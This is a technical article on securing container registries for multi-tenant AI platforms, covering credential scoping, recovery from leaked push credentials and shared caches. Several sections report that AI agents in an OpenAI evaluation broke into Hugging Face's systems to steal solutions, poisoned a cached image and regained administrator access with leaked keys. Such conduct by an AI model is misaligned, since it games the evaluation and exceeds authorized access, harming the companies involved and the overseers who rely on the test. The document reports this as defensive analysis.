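An AI platform would find it harder to do the same for tenant images. Docker could look up KICS releases because the project is public, but a customer's private app has no public releases, and its owner may push a new version at any time. The provider would have to compare each push with its own record of builds.

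### Why restoring the tags was not enough

Docker suspended the publisher account, disabled the malicious digests and restored the repository. Pulls of KICS again returned the genuine image from March 3. According to infosecge, the malicious images had been available for roughly 80 minutes.

Some copies lasted longer. A build machine that pulled "v2.1.20" at 13:00 UTC would still run the attacker's scanner the next day if it contacted the registry only for images it lacked. A mirror, a server that keeps local copies of images from another registry, could pass the malicious image to machines that had never contacted Docker Hub if it had fetched the image at 13:00 and did not check for changes.

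Docker therefore told users to delete the malicious images from their own machines, build machines and mirrors. Good and bad copies had the same tags, so Docker published nine digests for users to search for instead. The seven tags had pointed to three manifests, each listing two images for different types of processor.

Mirrors also make victims harder to count. If 500 machines pull KICS through one company mirror, Docker may see only one pull. Deleting the images could not recover data that the scanner had already sent, so Docker told users to replace any credentials the scanner could have accessed.

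### What the agents could change at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation by stealing the solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents' best-documented write access was to source code rather than to a registry. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* describes a stolen token for an automated GitHub account. The token let its holder change code and open pull requests, which are proposed changes for others to review, in a small subset of Hugging Face's internal repositories. As with IBM's build servers, an attacker with this access does not need to push an image, because the company's own builder will push one if the altered code passes review.

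According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used their access on July 13 to modify a private repository, open a draft pull request, and trigger the repository's automated build workflow, which ran code that sent a signal over the network. The pull request was then closed and its branch deleted. The change had not been merged, released or deployed.

trackr.live gives some of the credit to a policy that blocked malicious edits to the build scripts. The policy evidently did not keep the agents' code out of the build system, because the network signal came from there. Many companies build and test a proposed change before anyone has approved it, so the machine that does this should not hold a credential for pushing production images.

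The agents may have had other ways to reach images. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) mentions a stolen production secret that contained 136 keys, but does not specify whether any of them gave push access to a registry. Hugging Face therefore had good reason to check its images as well as its code.

### How Hugging Face checked its images

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days after the agents' last recorded action. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company verified its container images and published packages as clean, but does not explain how.

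Hugging Face published its technical timeline on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the published images and packages matched their expected digests, and a review of the source code found no unauthorized commits (saved changes), branches or changes to build workflows.

Hugging Face needed both checks, because comparing digests misses images built from altered code, and reviewing the code misses images that someone replaced afterwards.

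The code review result that noze reports is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which the agents did modify a repository. Hugging Face may have meant that no unauthorized change remained or reached a release. A reviewer repeating the exercise needs the code host's activity logs as well as the current branches, which won't show a branch that an intruder created and then deleted.

OpenAI's account supports the main conclusion that no altered software shipped. Both companies had an interest in limiting damage to their reputations, but OpenAI could also examine the agents' activity from its own side. When noze wrote its article, no independent investigator had confirmed Hugging Face's findings.

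The conclusion is also narrower than "clean" might suggest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that an intruder can have write access even if no unauthorized package ships. noze describes a comparison of published images but does not mention the images that Hugging Face builds for customers' Spaces, which Wiz was able to overwrite in 2024. Hugging Face was more cautious about Spaces on July 16, reporting only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public ones.

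### Why a registry cannot check itself

A comparison of digests is only as reliable as the list of expected digests, and noze does not explain where Hugging Face's list came from. The registry's own list is unsuitable because an attacker who overwrites a tag also changes that list.

Let *S*(*t*) be the digest that the registry now serves for tag *t*, and *E*(*t*) the digest that the provider expects. The registry passes the check if

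*S*(*t*) = *E*(*t*) for every tag *t*.

If the provider takes *E* from the registry's current list, *E* and *S* are the same list, so the check passes no matter how many images the attacker has replaced.

A signature that the registry adds automatically has the same weakness. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that such a signature shows a package matches what somebody uploaded. This protects users from a mirror that alters the package later, but a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

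The simplest outside record is a list of digests that the builder keeps in separate storage, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. A backup of the registry's list from before the theft would also work, if the provider knows when the theft happened. Running containers can fill some gaps, since Kubernetes reports the digest of each one's image. If a container started before the theft, that digest shows what the tag used to point to.

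A company that runs a registry may have internal records that its customers' credentials cannot alter. In the KICS case, the attacker had stolen Checkmarx's login but had not broken into Docker's own systems, so could not have altered any such records there. Docker still used the KICS source code to decide whether the new image was genuine.

### A false image in OpenAI's cache

The same agents also poisoned an image in a cache that stored copies of outside images for OpenAI's research systems, in an attack that began on July 9. According to OpenAI, they published their own image from an outside user's account, whose credentials were already exposed online, and then used a previously unknown flaw to make the cache store that image under the name of a trusted one.

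They swapped in the false image so that the target machine in their own test would start from it, which would have let them run commands on the machine and complete the task. The swap worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine pulled or ran the image. If the evaluation system had created or restarted such a target, it could have fetched the image and run it automatically.

Checking the outside registry would not have uncovered this swap, because the trusted image there had not changed. A provider that checks only its main registry can therefore miss a poisoned image that its machines are about to pull from a cache.

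On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected cluster and its storage, and removed the cache software from that research environment.

### Recovering after a push credential leaks

The responses at Docker, Hugging Face and OpenAI suggest a recovery procedure for a provider whose push credential has leaked. Its first two steps should happen together, within minutes if possible.

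1. Revoke the credential, along with any others the intruder could have copied. This list can be longer than it first appears. At Hugging Face, the agents had encoded much of what they took, and a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face found the rest by decoding the data, and it also began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. If the intruder has a key that signs login tokens, canceling individual tokens is not enough, because the intruder can make new ones. The provider has to replace the key and make every system that trusts it stop accepting the old one. trackr.live warns that some systems keep a cached copy of the old key for hours.

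2. Freeze pushes to every repository the credential covered. Otherwise, an image may change after someone has checked it. Customers will be unable to publish updates, but their running apps can continue. Blocking all pulls would be safer still, but new nodes could not start containers, so apps might fail as traffic rose. A reasonable compromise is to block pulls only from repositories that look suspicious, starting with platform images.

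3. Compare every digest with the outside record. The provider can do this without downloading whole images. It can fetch each manifest, usually a few kilobytes, and calculate the digest itself. For 5,000 customers with 20 tags each, that is 100,000 manifests, or about 33 minutes' work at 50 a second. The provider should keep a copy of any false image it finds, and note its digests, before removing it from the registry. It will need the digests to search other machines.

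4. Review the push logs. A push with a stolen credential can look normal on its own, so the provider should match each push to a build in the builder's records and investigate any that have no match. The logs may also reveal an image that an attacker pushed and later removed, which a comparison of current tags would miss. Pull logs show which machines fetched a false image. The volume can be a problem if the intruder is automated. Docker calculated that a person who spent 30 seconds on each of the roughly 17,600 actions at Hugging Face would need 147 hours. Hugging Face used AI models to analyze its logs and finished in hours.

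5. Clear the caches, starting with the mirrors. If the provider clears the nodes first, they may pull the false image again from a mirror. Deleting an image from a node also does not undo what the attacker's code did while it was running. The provider should stop any container that used the image, rebuild the node, and replace the secrets that the container could read. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes after the July intrusion, though it did not report finding a false image on them.

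6. Rebuild whatever the provider cannot verify. This includes images with no entry in the outside record and images built while an intruder could change the source code or packages. Base images have to come first, since the builder needs them to rebuild tenant images.

The comparison in step 3 can turn up several kinds of mismatch, and not all of them point to an attack:

| What the provider finds | Possible explanation | Response |
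|---|---|---|
| Tag and digest match the record | Nobody has replaced the image since the build | Keep it, unless an intruder could have altered the build |
| Known tag, unknown digest | Someone overwrote the image, as with five KICS tags | Block it and restore the recorded digest |
| Tag missing from the record | Someone created a false release, as with "v2.1.21", or the builder failed to record a real one | Block it until someone finds the matching build |
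| Known tag, digest of an older build | An engineer undid an update, or an attacker brought back a version with a known flaw | Check who moved the tag and why |
| Recorded image missing from the registry | Someone deleted it, or routine cleanup removed it | Check the logs, then restore or rebuild it |

Rebuilding is the slowest step, and the provider may not be able to do it alone. Hugging Face can rebuild a Space from the files the customer supplied. On a platform such as Replicate, where customers can build images on their own computers, the provider may have only the finished image. It would then have to ask each affected customer to rebuild and push the image, and some may no longer have the original files.

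A rebuild can also bring in new malicious code, because the builder downloads packages again. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install software libraries, would detect malicious code that a compromised repository had added to legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lockfiles that checked for tampering by default. A lockfile lists a project's expected packages and can include their hashes. Only two of the 25 package managers verified every package they downloaded. A provider rebuilding thousands of images should therefore check the packages against hashes recorded before the intrusion.

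An image rebuilt from unchanged files often has a different digest, because builders commonly include details such as the build time. The provider then cannot confirm the new image by comparing its digest with the old one. Before it allows pushes again, it has to record the new digest and update every deployment that refers to the old one.

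## Limiting what a registry credential can do

Recovering from a leaked push credential takes a lot of work because the credential could change many images. A provider can reduce the damage from a leak by limiting which actions each credential allows, which repositories it covers, how long it lasts, which workloads can use it, and which networks it works from.

### What each limit takes from a thief

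Someone who steals a pull-only credential cannot replace any image. They can still search the images for software flaws, passwords and private code, according to Wiz's *Secret-based cloud supply-chain attacks*. Alibaba Cloud made its clusters' pull credential pull-only after Wiz found that it could also push. For machines that only upload images, Wiz recommends push-only credentials, because a thief cannot use them to copy anyone's app.

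If a stolen credential covers only one repository, the thief can't use it to reach the others. Wiz also advises against letting automated software list a registry's repositories, since a thief could use the list to choose targets. Without the list, a thief with a broad credential has to guess repository names or find them elsewhere.

A short lifetime makes the credential worthless once it expires, although expiry does not undo a push that the thief has already made.

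The provider can also tie a credential to one workload, but the protection depends on when the workload is checked. Docker's token scheme uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the issuing service checks which workload is asking, a thief who copies a token can use it until it expires, but cannot get another without controlling that workload. Google's newer AI agent identities also prevent a copied token from working outside the agent's environment.

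A network limit stops a thief from using the credential on their own computer. In Wiz's example, an attacker finds a storage key on a server but can't use it because the storage accepts connections only from the company's build network. This helps less on an AI platform, where the attacker may already be running code on a builder or node inside the permitted network. It would help more against someone who copies a customer's registry login and uses it elsewhere, as an intruder could have done at Paperspace. But the customer's registry would have to support such a limit, and Wiz notes that some hosted services, including GitHub, do not.

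### Exchanging an identity for a token

A builder with a permanent password always has something worth stealing. Instead, a platform can let a workload prove what it is and receive a small, temporary right in return. Suppose customer 417 has just built an app, and a trusted publishing program needs to upload it:

1. The platform gives the publisher a signed identity token. The token names the job, the service that should accept it, and an expiry time a few minutes away.
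2. The publisher sends the identity token to an authorization service and asks to push to `tenants/417/app`.
3. The authorization service checks the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. It then looks up its policy, which lets jobs for customer 417 push to that repository and no other, and signs a registry token that lasts ten minutes.
4. The publisher uploads the image with the registry token. The registry checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether it covers this repository and action.

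The registry token contains this scope:

`repository:tenants/417/app:push`

If the publisher tried to upload to customer 418's repository instead, the registry would refuse. The registry does not need its own record of customers, because it trusts the permissions that the authorization service signs.

A real push token may also grant the right to pull. In Docker's example, the software requests both rights for a push, probably because it first checks which layers the registry already has. A thief could then copy customer 417's image as well as replace it, but still could not do either to another customer's image.

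Choosing a token's lifetime involves a trade-off. Docker tokens last 60 seconds unless the authorization service sets a different lifetime, though the token in Docker's example lasts an hour. A 20-gigabyte image takes about 27 minutes to upload over a 100-megabit connection, so a publisher with a ten-minute token might have to prove its identity again partway through.

The exchange protects little if a thief can steal a longer-lasting credential used to obtain the token. Docker's scheme also allows refresh tokens, which never expire and can be used to get new registry tokens for the same user with different scopes. Azure passwords create a similar problem. According to Microsoft, a registry login lasts three hours, but the password of a service principal, an identity for software, lasts a year by default. A thief with that password can keep logging in until it expires or someone revokes it.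 Azure's managed identities avoid this for the services that support them, because Azure supplies the login and the customer does not store a password.

### One password for 1,000 tenants, or one token for one

The following figures are illustrative. A platform has 1,000 tenants with one repository each. A thief can push an altered image every two seconds, and nobody notices the theft for 30 days.

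| Stolen credential | Tenants whose images the thief can copy | Tenants whose images the thief can replace | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent password, pull and push, all repositories | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 days |
| Ten-minute token, push only, all repositories | 0 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Permanent password, pull and push, one repository | 1 | 1 | 30 days |
| Ten-minute token, push only, one repository | 0 | 1 | 10 minutes |

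With the permanent password for all repositories, the thief can replace every image in about 33 minutes. They then have the rest of the month to copy apps and models, and to replace images again whenever tenants publish new versions.

If a provider shortens a credential's lifetime but doesn't limit it to one repository, 300 tenants are still exposed, and a thief who ran several uploads at once could reach all 1,000. Limiting the credential to one repository exposes only one tenant, however fast the thief works. A provider that can add only one of these limits should therefore choose the repository limit.

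A credential's lifetime matters more when a thief finds the credential long after someone used it. If IBM's build history had contained a token valid for ten minutes instead of passwords, the token would have expired before Wiz's researchers pulled the images.

Narrow tokens also make it easier to recover from a leak. If the shared password leaks, the provider has to check 1,000 repositories, and canceling the password interrupts every builder that uses it. With a leaked token, the provider has to check only one repository, and after ten minutes the token has expired and doesn't need to be canceled. However, the provider must run a service that issues tokens all day. With ten builds per tenant per day, it would issue 10,000 tokens a day, or about one every nine seconds. That is a light load, but if the service fails, no tenant can publish an update.

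### Broad defaults on Azure, Amazon and Google

Azure Container Registry's default roles cover the whole registry, so an identity with AcrPull can pull from every repository in it. Administrators can now set rights for a single repository, but before that, a company that wanted to separate its teams had to run several registries. A Microsoft employee posting as johshmsft (2025) announced the general release of these narrower rights on November 5, 2025, in *Azure Container Registry Repository Permissions with Attribute-based Access Control (ABAC)*. Registry-wide rights were still the default in January 2026, according to Microsoft's post of the same title (2026). Microsoft plans to change the default but has not given a date.

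In the newer mode, an administrator can attach a condition to a role, such as the name of a repository. If Azure cannot evaluate the condition, it denies access. A role without a condition still covers the whole registry, according to Microsoft's *Azure attribute-based access control (Azure ABAC) repository permissions in Azure Container Registry*. The older roles, including AcrPull, stop working in the newer mode, so Microsoft advises customers to assign the new roles without conditions before they switch. This is a sensible way to avoid an outage, but it doesn't narrow anyone's access until an administrator adds conditions.

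A condition can also cover more repositories than its author intended. An administrator can grant access by prefix, but Microsoft warns that the prefix needs a slash at the end. If a provider names its customers' repositories `tenant-1/app` through `tenant-1000/app`, the prefix `tenant-1/` covers one customer. Without the slash, it also covers customers 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and 1000, making 112 customers in total.

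In Azure, the built-in role for pushing also allows pulling, so a customer using the built-in roles cannot restrict a builder to pushing. The role for listing repositories does not accept conditions, so anyone who has it can see every repository name in the registry, and those names may include the names of other tenants.

People may hold Azure's general Owner, Contributor and Reader roles for reasons unrelated to images. In the default mode, these roles also grant rights over the images. The newer mode removes those rights, along with the automatic access that Azure's own build tasks had to the registry.

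Each Azure registry also has an admin account with full rights to pull and push images. It is off by default, and Microsoft describes it as mainly for testing, but customers have to turn it on if they use the Azure portal to deploy an image straight from a registry to Container Instances. The deployment only needs to pull one image, but the admin password allows its holder to replace every image in the registry. Everyone who logs in with the account appears as the same user, so if the password were stolen, the provider would struggle to tell the thief's pushes from its staff's.

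Amazon's registry, ECR, lets administrators set rights for a single repository. As of 2025, its login token lasted 12 hours and had all the registry rights of the identity that requested it, so a customer could limit the token only by limiting that identity's rights. Amazon's defaults do not always limit those rights, as Unit 42 found with AgentCore's starter toolkit.

Google's Artifact Registry uses the word "repository" differently, for a folder that can hold many different images. As of 2025, administrators could grant permissions on one repository or on a whole project, which covered every repository in it. If a provider kept 1,000 tenants' images in one Google repository, permission to push to it would cover all 1,000 tenants' images, even though it would look like permission for a single repository.

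### How a Kubernetes node gets the right to pull

Nodes need a different arrangement from builders because a node pulls a workload's image before the workload starts, so the workload cannot request access itself. The kubelet, the agent on each node, has to obtain permission to pull the image for it.

A cluster can store a pull secret for the registry, as at IBM, Alibaba Cloud and Paperspace. These secrets often last a long time because they are hard to replace, according to Kubernetes (2025).

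Kubernetes can also pull images using an identity that belongs to the whole node. The kubelet originally had built-in code for this, which worked only with the registries of Amazon, Azure and Google. Kubernetes later moved the job to separate plugins that can support any registry, and these became stable in version 1.26 (Kubernetes, 2022). According to the Kubernetes documentation, a plugin can fetch a short-lived credential from the cloud's metadata service whenever the node needs an image, so the cluster does not have to store a password. On Azure's Kubernetes service, the node's identity can only pull images by default, a restriction that would have prevented the mistake at Alibaba Cloud.

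But the node uses the same identity to pull images for every workload. If that identity can pull the images of 1,000 tenants, any tenant may be able to start a container from another's private image, and an attacker who takes over the node can download the images of all 1,000 tenants.

Kubernetes has been developing a narrower method, described in *KEP-4412* (2024), that relies on service accounts, the identities Kubernetes gives to workloads. When a workload needs an image, the kubelet requests a short-lived token for that workload's service account from the cluster's control interface. The control interface checks that a workload using the account is assigned to the kubelet's node, and that the node is allowed to request tokens for the service that will receive this one. The kubelet then passes the token to a plugin, which exchanges it for a temporary registry credential that the node uses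 to pull the image.

The plugin returns an ordinary login, so the registry does not need to change, but the method does not by itself make the login pull-only. If the provider has linked the service account to a cloud identity that can push, the temporary login can push too.

The newer method also controls access to images already on a node. The kubelet records which service account it used to pull each image (Kubernetes, 2025). A workload with the same account can reuse the local copy, while one with a different account triggers a fresh pull with its own credentials. Checking the registry at every start also keeps tenants out of each other's local copies, but it can spread a poisoned tag sooner. The newer method doesn't need to look up every tag at every restart. If an operator deletes a service account and creates it again, the new account has a different identifier, so it can't reuse the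 old account's local copies without a fresh pull.

Kubernetes introduced the method as an early test feature in version 1.33 and moved it to beta in version 1.34, where it is on by default. It is not among the features that became stable in version 1.37, released on August 26 (Kubernetes, 2026), so it is probably still in beta. Although the feature is on by default, nothing changes until an operator configures a plugin to use the tokens, and the plugin has to support them. JFrog, which sells a widely used registry, says in an updated version of *Level Up Your Container Security* (2025) that its plugin supports them on the Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

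### A node that runs many tenants

Even with per-workload identity, a node has at least the rights its workloads need. If the platform's 1,000 tenants run on 25 nodes, with 40 on each, an attacker who takes over a node can act as its kubelet, request a token for any service account in use there, and pull the images of those 40 tenants. With a shared node identity, the attacker could pull the images of all 1,000 tenants.

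For those 40 tenants, the pull right adds little, since the node already has their images on its disk. It matters more as new tenants arrive. If the platform moves ten new tenants to the node each day and the attacker goes unnoticed for 30 days, up to 340 tenants are exposed. Giving each tenant its own node would reduce the number to one, but it would be expensive on GPU machines, where sharing is often what keeps the service affordable.

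The control interface stops the attacker from requesting tokens for workloads on other nodes. If the attacker gains administrator rights over the whole cluster, as Wiz's researchers did at SAP, that check no longer helps.

### A stolen token that has not expired

Short token lifetimes work best against attackers who are slow to use a stolen token. A token found in yesterday's logs will have expired, but malicious code inside a build can use a new token within a second. The sandboxed build described for Spaces is a better defense against that code than a shorter lifetime, because the customer's code never has access to the token.

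Caching can also let the kubelet keep using a credential after the provider withdraws a workload's rights. The kubelet stores registry credentials for a set time, ten minutes in the Kubernetes developers' example, to avoid an exchange for every pull. It may go on using an old credential until the credential leaves the cache or the registry rejects it. Operators can turn the cache off, but then every pull requires an exchange.

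### Control of the issuing service

Anyone who controls the authorization service can issue a token for any repository and action, and the registry will accept it because the signature is genuine. An attacker can get this control by stealing the signing key, changing the policy, or forging the identity tokens that the service trusts. At OpenAI, leftover signing-key material was enough for agents to regain administrator access.

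The provider can make the signing key harder to steal by keeping it off the machines that use the tokens. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that a feature that lets an outside system sign a cluster's service account tokens was now stable. An attacker who copies the files on the cluster's control machines would then not find the key, but one who can still send requests to the signing system as the cluster may not need it.

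Azure's Contributor role can give its holder similar power over a single registry. Mahon (2026), in *Pandora’s Container Part 1*, showed that a Contributor can turn on a registry's admin account and read its password. Mahon also described creating repository tokens and choosing their permissions, though administrators would normally use these tokens to restrict access. A company could limit every builder and node to one repository and still have a dozen employees who can each give themselves permission to push to any repository in the registry.

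Azure's newer permission mode removes a Contributor's direct right to push but still lets them manage the registry's settings. An administrator who adopts it should test whether a Contributor can still gain push access by turning on the admin account. Mahon recommends assigning broad roles rarely and having them expire. A provider that doesn't need the admin account can also set an alert for when someone turns it on, since legitimate changes should be rare.

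## Separate repositories for each tenant, and the caches they still share

A provider can limit a credential to one tenant's images only if those images are stored in a location with its own permissions. Separation can be as weak as a naming convention or as strong as a separate cloud account for each customer. Even with separation, tenants usually share some storage, because keeping 50,000 copies of the same Python and GPU libraries is expensive.

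### Four degrees of separation

| Arrangement | What enforces the boundary | A single mistake that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name prefix in one repository | The provider's own software, which chooses the names | A naming bug, or one leaked push credential |
| Repository per tenant | The registry's permission check | A role or token that covers the whole registry |
| Registry per tenant | Separate logins and settings | An identity with rights over every registry |
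| Cloud account or project per tenant | The cloud company's account system | A deployment role that can act in every account |

When tenants share a repository, tag prefixes such as those in `417-v1` and `418-v1` help staff find each customer's images but don't restrict access to them. Docker's token scheme grants rights over a whole repository, so a builder that can push customer 417's image can also overwrite customer 418's, unless the registry blocks changes to existing tags.

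If each tenant has its own repository, the registry can refuse a push to tenant 418's repository from a token that covers only tenant 417's. This protection fails if the provider gives every builder a role that covers all the repositories. The provider should also name each repository with a number it never reuses. If customers chose the names, a new customer who took a closed account's name might get its repository, and any machines still pulling from it could then receive the new customer's images.

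If each tenant has its own registry, a registry-wide role exposes only one customer. The danger is then in whatever manages the registries. At SAP, one open server gave access to two registries.

On Amazon's cloud, a separate registry means a separate account, because each account comes with one registry, according to Tutorials Dojo, a training site. A separate cloud account can also separate the tenant's machines, networks and stored secrets. The provider still has to deploy software in every account, and an attacker who stole a role that could deploy to all of them would have access to every tenant.

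### What separation costs with 50,000 tenants

The limits below come from AWS's *Amazon ECR endpoints and quotas* and the corresponding pages from Microsoft and Google Cloud. The three AWS limits are defaults that customers can ask AWS to raise.

| Limit | Value | With 50,000 tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Images in one Amazon repository | 100,000 | 2 images each, if all share the repository |
| Amazon repositories per account and region | 100,000 | 2 repositories each |
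| Amazon image pushes per account and region | 10 a second | 83 minutes to push one image each |
| Azure storage, Premium plan | 100 TiB per registry | About 2 GiB each |
| Azure repository tokens, Premium plan | 50,000 per registry | 1 each |
| Google repository creations and deletions | 30 a minute per region | About 28 hours to create one each |

If 50,000 tenants shared a single Amazon repository, it would be full once each had published two versions. On Google's registry, the standard Docker method for listing a repository's images stops at 10,000 entries, according to Google Cloud. A tool relying on it to check all 50,000 tenants' images after a break-in could miss four-fifths of them. Google's own listing command does not have this limit.

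A repository per tenant fits within these limits, but only just on Azure, where one token per tenant uses the whole allowance. A provider that wanted separate push and pull tokens would need a second registry or Azure's own identities. Microsoft's *Container image storage in Azure Container Registry* says customers can create as many repositories as they need, up to the storage limit. That limit allows 2 GiB per tenant, which is not much for images that contain models. The share was even smaller before February 2026, when *Azure Container Registry Premium SKU Now Supports 100 TiB Storage* (johnsonshi_msft, 2026) announced an increase from 40 TiB.

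Amazon's limit used to be the tighter one. AWS's *Amazon ECR announces 10x increase in repository limit to 100,000* (2024) puts the previous default at 10,000 repositories, so this platform would have needed five accounts or a special increase. Providers can now also set an alarm to warn them before they reach the limit, using the repository count described in AWS's *Amazon ECR now supports additional metrics for monitoring repositories* (2026).

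The push limit applies to the whole account in a region, however many repositories it has. If each tenant builds ten times a day, the platform pushes 500,000 images a day, or 5.8 a second on average. Pushes could exceed the limit of ten a second on a busy afternoon, and one customer's runaway script could delay everyone else's updates.

A registry per tenant would be expensive on Azure, which charges a daily rate for each registry. The cheapest plan also lacks private network connections and rules about which internet addresses can connect, so a provider that chose it would separate its tenants but could not restrict which networks stolen credentials work from. Azure also limits each resource group, a container for related cloud resources, to 800 resources of one type, although Microsoft exempts some types. If registries are not exempt, the provider would need 63 groups.

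Separate registries also need their own copies of shared layers. If 50,000 tenants' images all start from the same 5 GB base, the provider stores 250 TB instead of 5 GB. Giving each tenant a separate account takes just as much storage, but each account gets its own registry quotas. The provider then has to create, monitor and eventually close 50,000 accounts, and apply every change of security settings to all of them.

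For most platforms, a repository per tenant is the sensible default. Separate accounts make sense for a few customers whose models or data justify the extra work.

### What AI platforms have disclosed

In Amazon's AgentCore workshop, the customer's container image stays in their own AWS account. This keeps it apart from other companies' images, but not from the customer's other agents, Unit 42 found.

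Replicate names its repositories after the customer and the model, which suggests at least one repository per tenant, but the names don't indicate which credentials can push to those repositories. Google runs each deployed agent in a separate project, but Unit 42's agent could still read platform images in Google's shared repositories.

Neither Hugging Face's 2024 account of its fixes nor Smithery's 2026 announcement of its new platform explains how the company separates customers' images. To find out how well a provider has separated its tenants, a customer should ask which identities can push to its repository and what else those identities can change.

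### A separate registry for platform images

Suppose a provider keeps its base image at `platform/python-base` and customers' apps at `tenants/417/app`, both in the same registry. If a builder has a push credential for the whole registry, a customer who steals it can replace the base image as well as other tenants' apps. Restricting the builder to `tenants/` would protect the base image, but a mistake in that rule would put every customer at risk.

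The platform operator can remove this dependence by moving the platform images to another registry, in an account that only the release pipeline can write to. Builders and nodes still need to pull the images, so they get read access. No machine that runs customer code should have an identity that can push to that registry or grant itself permission to do so.

The provider also has to block indirect ways of changing the images, such as the route through IBM's build servers. The release pipeline should run on machines that never build customers' Dockerfiles. It should not reuse cached layers from customers' builds or start from an image in the tenants' registry.

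The Kubernetes project keeps its official images apart from its contributors' builds. A contributor writing for Kubernetes (2026) described a workflow that published images successfully but did not make them publicly available, because publishing in the official registry required further steps in a set order. The project's image promoter copies images to that registry and signs them, according to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026). An AI platform could use the same arrangement for its base and helper images, which would add one registry for perhaps a few dozen images and protect every customer.

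### What tenants still share

Even with separate repositories, tenants may share stored layers and several kinds of cache. The risk depends on what another tenant can do with them:

| Shared item | Read another tenant's content? | Alter it? | Learn that it exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers stored once | Only if the registry fails to check repository rights | No | Possibly, if the registry skips a repeat upload |
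| Layers mounted from another repository | Only if the registry fails to check rights to the source | No | Possibly, from whether the mount succeeds |
| Build cache | Yes, if tenants can fetch each other's entries | Yes, if tenants can write shared entries | Yes, from a faster build |
| Pull-through mirror | Yes, if it serves private images without checking rights | Yes, if a tenant can change what a name returns | Yes, from a faster download |
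| Images on a node | Yes, if the node skips the credential check | No | Yes, if the container starts without a download |

### Stored layers

A registry can store a layer once and let many images refer to it. The layer's address is its digest, so the registry accepts bytes *x* at address *D* only if

H(*x*) = *D*.

An attacker therefore cannot push altered bytes to the same address. Editing the file on the registry's disk would not work either, because the node checks the hash after downloading. An intruder with access to the disk could still delete the layer, and every image that used it would then fail to start on a new node.

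AWS explains that its registry checks whether each layer in a push has been uploaded before, and skips the upload if it has. If a registry makes this check across all tenants' repositories, a customer can push a copy of a layer and see whether somebody already has it. The customer needs the exact bytes, so this mostly reveals that someone on the platform uses a particular public image. It would be more serious if a layer contained a known file with a four-digit PIN in it, because an attacker who could reproduce everything else exactly, including the file's timestamp, could make 10,000 versions and find the one already in the registry.

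Mounting is a related shortcut in the industry standard for registries. A builder can ask the registry to attach a layer from another repository to its own instead of uploading the layer again. The registry has to check that the builder is allowed to pull from the other repository. Without that check, a tenant who had learned a private layer's digest, perhaps from a leaked manifest, could attach the layer to their own repository and download it.

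A provider can turn off mounting between tenants and allow it only from the platform's base images. Tenants would lose little, since most of what they share comes from those images.

### Build caches

A build cache saves the results of earlier build steps. To find a saved result, the builder calculates a key from the step's inputs, such as the instruction, the files it uses and the layer before it:

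*k* = H(instruction, files, previous layer)

The cache returns the saved output, *y*, but the builder cannot use *k* to check it, because *k* is a hash of the inputs. To know whether *y* is right, the builder would have to run the step again, which the cache is meant to avoid.

Suppose customers 417 and 418 start from the same base image and install the same list of packages, so their builds calculate the same cache key. If 417's build can write to the shared cache, it can save an altered layer under that key. Customer 418's next build then includes the altered layer, and the builder pushes the finished image to the right repository with a valid credential. Neither separate repositories nor the image's digest would prevent this. Saving a digest of each output in the cache would only detect later changes, because 417 would have supplied that digest too.

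Letting the builder write the cache entries is safer than letting the customer's code write them. Even then, a build step may depend on something the cache key doesn't include, such as a file it downloads. If a customer can influence that download, they can change the output without changing the key.

The simplest protection is a separate cache for each tenant. This slows each customer's first build, which matters on AI platforms because GPU libraries can take up several gigabytes. A provider can recover most of the speed by putting common libraries in its base images, or by offering a second cache that tenants can read but only a trusted job can write to.

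### Pull-through mirrors

A pull-through mirror fetches an image from an outside registry when somebody first requests it, then serves the saved copy to everyone else. If the requester supplies a digest, their machine can check what the mirror returns, but if they supply a tag, they have to trust the mirror's record of what the tag points to. The agents in OpenAI's research systems exploited this kind of trust by making a cache store their own image under a trusted image's name.

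A mirror can also leak private images if it fetches an image with one customer's login and then serves the copy to other customers without checking that the outside registry allows them access. A shared mirror should therefore hold only public images.

Cloud quotas make it hard to give every tenant a mirror. AWS allows 50 pull-through rules per registry and does not raise the limit. Google Cloud allows an organization 600 reads a minute from Docker Hub in each region. If 50,000 tenants' mirrors each made one read, the reads would take 83 minutes. Separate Google projects would not help, because the limit covers the whole organization. With a shared mirror, Google fetches the image once, and later requests do not count towards the Docker Hub limit.

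### Private images already on a node

The last shared cache is the node's own disk. Suppose customer 417's private image, with its model weights, is already on a node that also runs containers for customer 418. Customer 418 names that image in their own configuration. If the pull policy is to download only missing images, the node starts the local copy without contacting the registry. Customer 418 can then copy the weights out of their new container.

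This works only if the platform lets customers choose which image to run. Tenant 418 must also know the image's name and get a container onto the right node. Neither of these requirements is a strong protection, because names such as `tenants/417/app` are easy to guess and a customer who starts enough containers will eventually get one on the right node.

The older remedy is to make the node contact the registry every time it starts a container. The Kubernetes admission check AlwaysPullImages forces this for every workload. The node has to present a credential that the registry accepts to confirm the manifest, but it does not download the layers again.

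The extra traffic is small. If 50,000 containers restarted together, their 50,000 manifest requests would take 25 seconds at Amazon's default limit of 2,000 a second. *KEP-2535* (2021), Kubernetes' design for a newer check, points out the larger drawback, which is that a container cannot start while the registry is unavailable, even if its image is already on the node.

### The newer Kubernetes check

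The newer check makes the kubelet remember which credentials have successfully pulled each image. It works like this:

1. Before a pull, the kubelet records that it is about to fetch the image. If it crashes partway through, it will not later mistake the image for one that the operator put there in advance.
2. After a successful pull, it records a hash of the credential and which Kubernetes secret the credential came from.
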